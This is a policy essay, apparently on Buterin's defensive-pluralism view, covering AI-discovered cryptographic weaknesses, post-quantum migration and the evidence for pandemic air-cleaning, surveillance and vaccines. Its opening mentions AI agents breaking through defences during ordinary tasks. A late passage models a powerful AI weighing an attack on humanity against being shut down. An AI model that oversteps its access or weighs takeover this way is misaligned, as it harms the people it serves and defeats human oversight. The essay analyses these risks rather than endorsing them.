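The damage was small, perhaps partly because the agents were trying to finish ordinary tasks, not to cause harm. That is little comfort, because the defenses failed even against agents that weren't hostile. A future with many balanced AIs also depends on people learning from partial failures, which they can't do during the months before anyone tells them. The cases also complicate the argument for leaving the strongest AI with a few careful companies, since it was those companies' own agents that broke in.

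### A weakness in the mathematics

In late 2026, AI also found weaknesses in the mathematics that software relies on. Unlike the coding mistakes described so far, these weaknesses cannot be corrected.

Much of the internet's security depends on problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. For example, multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product takes an enormous amount of work if they are large enough. RSA encryption relies on this problem, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different one. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, notes that the two methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments. A program with a flawless proof of security can still be unsafe if the proof assumes that such a problem is hard and that assumption is wrong.

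Large quantum computers could solve both problems. None exists yet, but governments and companies have spent years preparing replacements for today's vulnerable cryptography, called post-quantum cryptography. The main ones rely on the geometry of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Two discoveries became public within a week, and many people confused them, as Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. At the end of November, Anthropic published work on lattices by one of its models. The work slightly weakens the mathematical case for two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but doesn't break either.

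The other discovery concerns weaknesses in cryptography already in use. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies told the American government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms, published their methods or given exact dates for the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

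On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of America's most sensitive networks to hurry their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) the same day. The NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, also received a briefing. He told organizations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk.

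Johnson describes how secrecy let rumors spread quickly, including fears that banks were days away from disaster. Secrecy also left ordinary defenders without the facts they needed to set priorities. A hospital that can afford to replace only half of its equipment this year doesn't know which half is in danger, or whether the weakness makes attacks possible or just easier than people thought.

### How long replacement takes

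Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027. Others will take longer. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order had already moved federal agencies' deadline from 2035 to 2030, and that Google was aiming for 2029. The NSA's advice includes listing where an organization uses the vulnerable methods and deciding what to do about equipment that can't be updated.

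In the worst case, the weakness allows practical attacks and a hostile group finds it after some delay. The table shows how long each organization would then be exposed, counting from the start of December 2026 to the end of the planned period.

| Organization | Planned completion | Exposure if attackers need 6 months | Exposure if attackers need 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | 1 month | None |
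| Google | 2029 | 31 months | 13 months |
| Federal agencies | 2030 | 43 months | 25 months |

These plans may speed up now, and organizations usually replace their most important systems first. But even a fast replacement does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now, to read when they can. If a hospital needs four years to switch and its records must stay private for 20, the old cryptography has to hold for 24 years, because a record sent just before the switch still needs 20 years of protection.

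The replacement is not entirely certain to be secure either. Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the two lattice standards over the long run. Engineers can reduce the risk by encrypting with an old method and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. They can also make the method easy to change later, which specialists call crypto-agility.

### The difficulty for pluralists

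This case should trouble people who want power spread widely. Defenders got a warning because two companies had models stronger than anything on the market, looked for dangerous abilities before release, and kept quiet about what they found. If an open-weight model had had this ability first, anyone who downloaded it could have searched for the same weakness, and nobody could have held the details back while others prepared. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *AI #197* that some of AI's new abilities may have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead.

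If the usual gap of three to eight months between closed and open models applied here, an open model might find the weaknesses around the middle of 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to be safe but most other organizations don't. The delay may be longer, because the companies used unreleased models and because general tests are weak evidence of a model's ability to discover new mathematics. But the companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs," and both found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that others can too. If four more groups each had an even chance of finding them within a year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 94 percent.

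A pluralist can reply that two companies were involved here. A single company far ahead of everyone could have kept the weakness for its own use or quietly given it to one government, and no outsider would have known. A company gains less by hiding a discovery if it suspects its rival has made the same one. Two or three close rivals, each able to expose the others, therefore fit Buterin's view better than a lone leader does.

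This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because both companies are American and told the same government. The NSA protects American communications and also spies on foreign ones. A government in Brazil or India has to trust that the NSA is not exploiting the weakness while everyone else waits for details. Britain is in a better position only because the NSA chose to brief it.

The better reply is that replacement encryption was already available when the warning came, so no leading AI had to invent it in a hurry. NIST, the American standards agency, asked cryptographers around the world for post-quantum methods in 2016, let them attack one another's designs in public for years, and published the first standards in 2024. Any country can use the results without permission. This is a case of d/acc at its best, and it answers Kokotajlo's challenge to name defenses that people could start before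 the dangerous AI arrives.

Pluralists should therefore worry less about how long the leaders' head start is than about how it compares with the time defenders need to replace vulnerable systems. Cutting a month from that time protects people as much as adding a month to the head start, and it gives nobody extra power. For now, though, the two times are so far apart that defenders need both faster replacement and a longer head start. A government agency that takes four years to change its cryptography isn't safe if everyone gets the strongest AI within three months. Until that changes, the most defensible version of pluralism is to give the strongest models to defenders in many countries first and to the public soon afterwards.

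### Measuring the balance

Buterin's claim is about the future, but several measurements would show whether the world is moving toward his end state.

The most direct test is to compare how long attackers take to use a newly published flaw with how long owners take to fix it. Security companies already measure both. If attackers still took five days but owners went from 55 days to two, defense would be winning in practice. Averages can mislead, since an attacker needs only the machines that are fixed last, so researchers should also report how many machines remain unfixed after a year, particularly in hospitals and utilities.

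Another useful test would give each new AI model the same budget to search the same important programs for serious flaws. If each generation found fewer than the last, developers would be running out of flaws to fix, but if the number held steady, they would still be far from that point. Firefox's 271 fixes don't show which is happening, because the browser may now be nearly free of flaws, or better models may find hundreds more.

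Researchers can estimate how many flaws remain in a program by having two teams search it separately. Suppose one team finds 50 flaws and the other finds 20, including 10 that the first team also found. The first team has found half of the second team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws. That means there are about 100 in total, of which neither team has found about 40. The teams should use different AIs, because two copies of the same AI would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the program look safer than it is.

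If attackers moved from breaking into updated machines to stealing passwords, bribing employees and hunting for neglected equipment, that would suggest the code itself had become hard to attack. Buterin would then be right about software, and the remaining danger would lie mostly with the people and organizations that use it.

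## Pandemic defense as a test

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. Protecting people from an airborne disease takes longer, because it means changing buildings, habits and immune systems. Buterin still expects pandemic defense to do well, and his reply to *AI 2027* gives an estimate specific enough to check.

### Eighteen times less spread

The estimate concerns the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak shrinks only when this number is below 1. For measles among people with no immunity, epidemiologists usually put it between 12 and 18.

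Buterin thinks several defenses combined could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20. In his estimate, better air would cut it by a factor of 4. Telling people immediately that they are infected, so that they can quarantine, would cut it by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system in the airways would cut it by a factor of 1.5. He concludes that no airborne disease that exists today, not even measles, could keep spreading against these defenses.

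The three factors multiply to 18, which would reduce measles's reproduction number from 15 to about 0.8, only slightly below the threshold of 1 above which cases grow. With a 10-fold reduction, the bottom of Buterin's range, the number would be 1.5 and measles would keep spreading. It would also keep spreading without the immune boost, the most speculative of the three factors, because the number would be 1.25.

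The multiplication also assumes that every measure reaches everyone. In Buterin's story about 2042, only 60 percent of people follow the protocol. If each measure reaches a random 60 percent of contacts between people, better air still lets through 40% + 60%/4 = 55 percent of the infections that would otherwise occur. By the same calculation, quarantine lets through 60 percent and stronger immunity 80 percent. Together they let through 0.55 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 26 percent, so infections fall by a factor of only 3.8.

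| Share of contacts each measure reaches | Total cut | Measles (15 without defenses) | A disease at 3 without defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.8 times | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 7.3 times | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 11 times | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 18 times | 0.8 | 0.2 |

These illustrative figures assume that people mix at random, that each measure works equally well regardless of the others, and that missing one measure doesn't make a person more likely to miss the rest. The last assumption is doubtful, because a district that can't afford filters probably can't afford testers either. If the same 60 percent of contacts got all the protection and the other 40 percent got none, the measures together would cut transmission by a factor of only 2.3. A disease with a reproduction number of 3 would then fall to 1.3 and keep spreading.

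The threefold cut from quarantine also depends on tests detecting the virus early enough. If people pass on 40 percent of infections before any test can detect it, even perfect quarantine afterwards reduces the spread only by a factor of 2.5.

### Clean air in a room

The fourfold cut from better air is the largest factor and has the most evidence. Much of the recent enthusiasm is for far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, which inactivates germs but barely penetrates living cells in the skin and eyes. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* explains that the lamps can therefore shine throughout an occupied room.

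Researchers measure such lamps in equivalent air changes per hour. A lamp worth ten air changes removes live germs as fast as replacing all the air in the room with clean air ten times an hour. Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues tested lamps on airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber (*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, 2022). Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues tested them on a mouse virus in a room where people were cleaning cages (*222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, 2024). The lamps achieved 35 to 184 equivalent air changes per hour in the chamber and 1,480 in the cage room, according to Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, 2026).

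By that standard, a fourfold cut is modest. In a room with well-mixed air, the amount of live virus is inversely proportional to the rate at which it disappears. A typical classroom in *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* (Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues, 2025) had 3.3 air changes an hour. Cutting the virus fourfold there would take about 10 more air changes an hour, and 35 more would cut it nearly twelvefold.

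Portable filters usually add much less. Sun and colleagues put four purifiers in each classroom, which by the same arithmetic added 2.9 air changes an hour, enough to cut airborne virus by a little under half. Across 200 classrooms, the odds of high virus levels were half as great with real filters as with dummies, but the uncertainty was so wide that the true effect could have been a large reduction or a large increase. The real filters did reduce the number of virus types in the air by about one per room.

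### Trials in care homes and schools

People care more about illness than about germs in the air, and trials that measure illness have been disappointing. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these trials in care homes, reported in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*. They randomly chose which of 91 English homes would get filters in shared rooms and up to 16 bedrooms. The 1,158 residents they followed had about one respiratory infection each per winter with or without the filters.

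Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested conventional ultraviolet appliances in four Australian aged care homes over 110 weeks, switching them on and off in different zones. The main analysis found 9 percent fewer infections, which could be chance. The team later extended the trial and added another analysis, which found a statistically significant drop of 12 percent. A smaller Australian trial, *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care*, put filters in the rooms of 135 residents. Of these residents, 25 percent had infections with filters and 34 percent without, a difference that could also be chance.

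Kristensen and colleagues report a much larger effect from far-UVC in Denmark, but their trial is much weaker evidence. They did not assign homes at random, and only one home had lamps in common rooms alone. That home had 88 percent fewer infections that needed hospital treatment than the ten homes without lamps, but it also had younger residents and daily cleaning of its common rooms. A second home, which had lamps in bedrooms as well, had only 31 percent fewer, although more lamps should have helped more. One author works for the company that makes the lamps. The researchers call the results preliminary.

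Trials in schools have had similar results. Lau, Bovaird and Nosham (2026), in *The Efficacy of Portable Air Filters in Classrooms on Indoor Air Quality*, compared real filters with fans in 317 Nebraska classrooms and found no overall effect on absence due to illness during the year. Vieira, Bartell and colleagues (2025), in *HIFIVE*, gave 435 Los Angeles classrooms real filters one year and dummies the other. Fine particles fell by 40 to 50 percent, but attendance did not change. These schools already had good filters in their central ventilation, so the added filters had less room to help.

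The most encouraging school trial took place in Milan, where the air is dirtier. *The Effect of Air Purifiers in Schools* (2025) reports 32 percent less fine-particle pollution and 12.5 percent less absence. *Air purifiers in classrooms for infection control* (Julin, Elgersma and colleagues, 2026) notes that the effect on absence is statistically significant only by a looser standard than usual.

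| Trial | Setting | Equipment | Result (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues | 91 English care homes | Filters | 8% fewer infections (36% fewer to 33% more) |
| Shoubridge and colleagues | 4 Australian care homes | Conventional ultraviolet | 9% fewer infections (23% fewer to 9% more) |
| Kristensen and colleagues | 12 Danish care homes, not randomized | Far-UVC | 88% fewer infections in one home (66% to 96% fewer), 31% fewer in another (77% fewer to 107% more) |
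| Lau and colleagues | 317 Nebraska classrooms | Filters, some with ultraviolet | No overall change in absence through illness |
| Vieira and colleagues | 435 Los Angeles classrooms | Filters | No change in attendance (0.3% lower to 0.3% higher) |

A fourfold cut in illness would mean 75 percent fewer infections. The two randomized care-home trials in the table rule out a reduction that large for the equipment they used, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Hay and colleagues designed their trial to detect a 50 percent reduction and acknowledge that it could have missed one of 25 percent.

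The price of filters matters if their benefit is small. Hay and colleagues estimate that 15 filters would cost a home about £10,275 over five years, including electricity and replacement parts, and that the total for all care homes in England would be up to £154 million. Based on current evidence, they advise homes not to buy filters.

### Why illness falls less than germs

Part of the explanation is that people ran the filters on low settings. *Lessons learned from using high efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filtration units* reports that staff kept the English filters on their lowest settings, which the researchers expected residents to accept more readily. At that setting, a bedroom filter supplied 60 cubic meters of clean air an hour. That would give a 40-cubic-meter room 1.5 air changes an hour, far fewer than a fourfold cut requires.

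People also catch diseases in places the equipment doesn't reach. The Australian appliances were in corridors and dining rooms but not bedrooms, and residents and staff moved freely between treated and untreated areas. If residents caught 30 percent of their infections from the air in treated rooms, cutting those infections by three quarters would prevent 22.5 percent of all infections, and even perfect lamps would prevent only 30 percent.

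Some infections also spread by touch, or through the air between people sitting close together, before a filter across the room can clean it. Hay and colleagues suggest that in care homes these routes may matter more than virus drifting across a room.

Long exposure weakens the effect further. In a standard model, the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−*d*), where *d* is the dose a person inhales. Someone who spends all day near a sick neighbor might inhale a dose of 3, which gives a 95 percent chance of infection. Cutting that dose to a quarter still leaves a 53 percent chance. For someone who passes through briefly and inhales a dose of 0.1, the same cut lowers the chance from 9.5 percent to 2.5 percent, a nearly fourfold reduction. Clean air may therefore protect people in shops and trains better than people who live together.

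Buterin has a good reply to these trials. They treated a few rooms while staff, visitors and families still brought in infections from outside, whereas he proposes treating nearly all shared indoor air. Small reductions in transmission also compound over many rounds of infection, so a benefit too small for a trial to detect could be enough to make an outbreak with a reproduction number of 1.05 die out.

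But his factor of 4 is still a hope. If clean air cut spread by only 9 percent where it was present, as in the Australian result, and the other measures worked as he expects, together they would cut spread by a factor of 2.2 at 60 percent coverage. A disease with a reproduction number of 3 would fall only to about 1.4, instead of 0.8.

Better trials are under way. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a trial of 848 devices in 12 French nursing homes that is due to end in April 2026. Some devices contain hidden filters that block the ultraviolet light, so neither staff nor residents can tell which ones work. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial of far-UVC in Canadian long-term care, which should show whether the Danish result was real.

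### Finding an outbreak early

Filters work even before anyone detects an outbreak, but quarantine and vaccines require someone to detect it first. Buterin wants sensors that read the genetic material of every virus in the environment. The usual laboratory method, PCR, copies sequences that scientists already know, so it can miss a new virus. He argues that with enough sequencing, a disease could not spread around the world undetected.

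Current systems fall well short of this. In 2025 the wastewater network of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention covered more than 40 percent of Americans and cost about $125 million a year. It tested mostly for known viruses, such as those that cause Covid and flu. The Trump administration proposed cutting the network's budget to about $25 million. A separate federal program tests volunteers at airports and wastewater from aircraft, and the nonprofit SecureBio sequences everything it finds in sewage from several American cities.

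Reading everything is expensive because a new virus makes up a tiny part of what is in a sewer. If one fragment in 10 million came from the virus once 1 percent of a city had caught it in the past week, a laboratory that read a billion fragments would see 100 of them. If it needed ten to be confident, it could raise the alarm when 0.1 percent of the city had caught the virus. Reading ten times as much would let it raise the alarm at 0.01 percent. For an outbreak that doubles every four days, that is about 13 days sooner. (The real proportions vary widely from virus to virus.)

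Thirteen days is a lot of time for people who already have testers and masks and can act the same afternoon, but it is much less useful to a city that would spend it arguing about whether the alarm was real.

### How fast a vaccine can come

Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus. Designing a vaccine took days, and Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose about nine weeks after the genome appeared. Most of the remaining time went into trials and manufacturing. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder, wants to cut the total to 100 days, partly by preparing prototypes for whole families of viruses in advance.

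American policy has moved the other way. In May 2025 the government cancelled awards to Moderna worth about $766 million for vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic strains. In August it began ending 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna makes. In December CEPI promised up to about $54 million to keep Moderna's bird flu vaccine moving toward approval. That helps, but the cancellations show how quickly one government can set back a defense that everyone needs when it changes its policy.

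Developing vaccines quickly also does little for the people who receive them last. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorizations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a Covid vaccine. Buterin's plan for open recipes and local production addresses this directly, though a local factory still needs ingredients, trained staff and a way to check each batch.

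Vaccines and clean air work better together, because air defenses that fail to stop an outbreak can still slow it. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 new infections per round, with five days between rounds. At a reproduction number of 2, it would reach about 100 million new infections per round by day 100, if enough people remained to infect. At 1.2, it would reach about 3,800, few enough for a vaccine to make a great difference. But by day 326, which is how long the first Covid vaccine took, it would reach about 14 million even at 1.2. Weak air defenses are therefore much more useful if a vaccine takes 100 days than if it takes 326.

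### An attacker who can choose

Critics of this whole approach point out that an attacker, unlike a natural outbreak, can choose the disease, time and place that the defenses handle worst. Average coverage is therefore misleading. A country where each measure reaches 80 percent of contacts overall may have a region where each reaches only 20 percent. A disease that would infect an average of 3 people per case without any measures would still infect about 2.1 there, and travelers would keep carrying it to better-protected places.

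Refitting buildings is also slow. If owners refit 3 percent of them a year, 60 percent will have clean air after 20 years. Portable filters and lamps are faster to install, and the English trial equipped dozens of homes in a few seasons, but people have to keep them running. Advanced AI may speed up equipment production, as Buterin expects, but landlords must still agree to install the equipment and somebody must pay for it.

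He also admits that a biological war fought with advanced AI would be "extremely dangerous" whatever people did. He relies instead on a powerful AI being deterred from attacking because the attack would probably fail in part.

That could work on an AI with something to lose. Suppose it values its present position at 60, complete control at 100, and a failed attack at 0 because people would shut it down. An attack with a 90 percent chance of complete success is worth 90, so the AI attacks. If defenses lower the chance to 40 percent, an attack is worth only 40, and the AI does better by leaving people alone. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, two hostile rival AIs make a similar calculation.

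The result is different for someone who does not fear retaliation. A person who wants as many deaths as possible may place no value on the present, and may count a partly successful attack as worth 50 and a completely successful one as worth 100. With the same 40 percent chance of complete success, attacking is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Even with a 1 percent chance of complete success, attacking is worth more than 50.

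Strong defenses might convince that person that a biological attack is not worth the effort, but the person may then choose another kind of attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to use biological weapons in the early 1990s, then killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Deterrence also depends on what an attacker believes. Filters whose benefit is hard to detect in a trial of 91 care homes are unlikely to deter an attacker, though a cautious AI might hesitate because it couldn't be sure how well they worked. Clear evidence from larger trials would therefore help deter attackers and help buyers decide what to install.

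Defenses have to limit the harm directly when attackers can't be deterred. If defenses hold the reproduction number at 0.8, an outbreak that begins with 1,000 infected people ends after about 1,000/(1 − 0.8) = 5,000 infections, whatever the attacker wanted. If they hold it only at 1.3, the outbreak keeps growing until people change their behavior, enough of them become immune, or a vaccine arrives.
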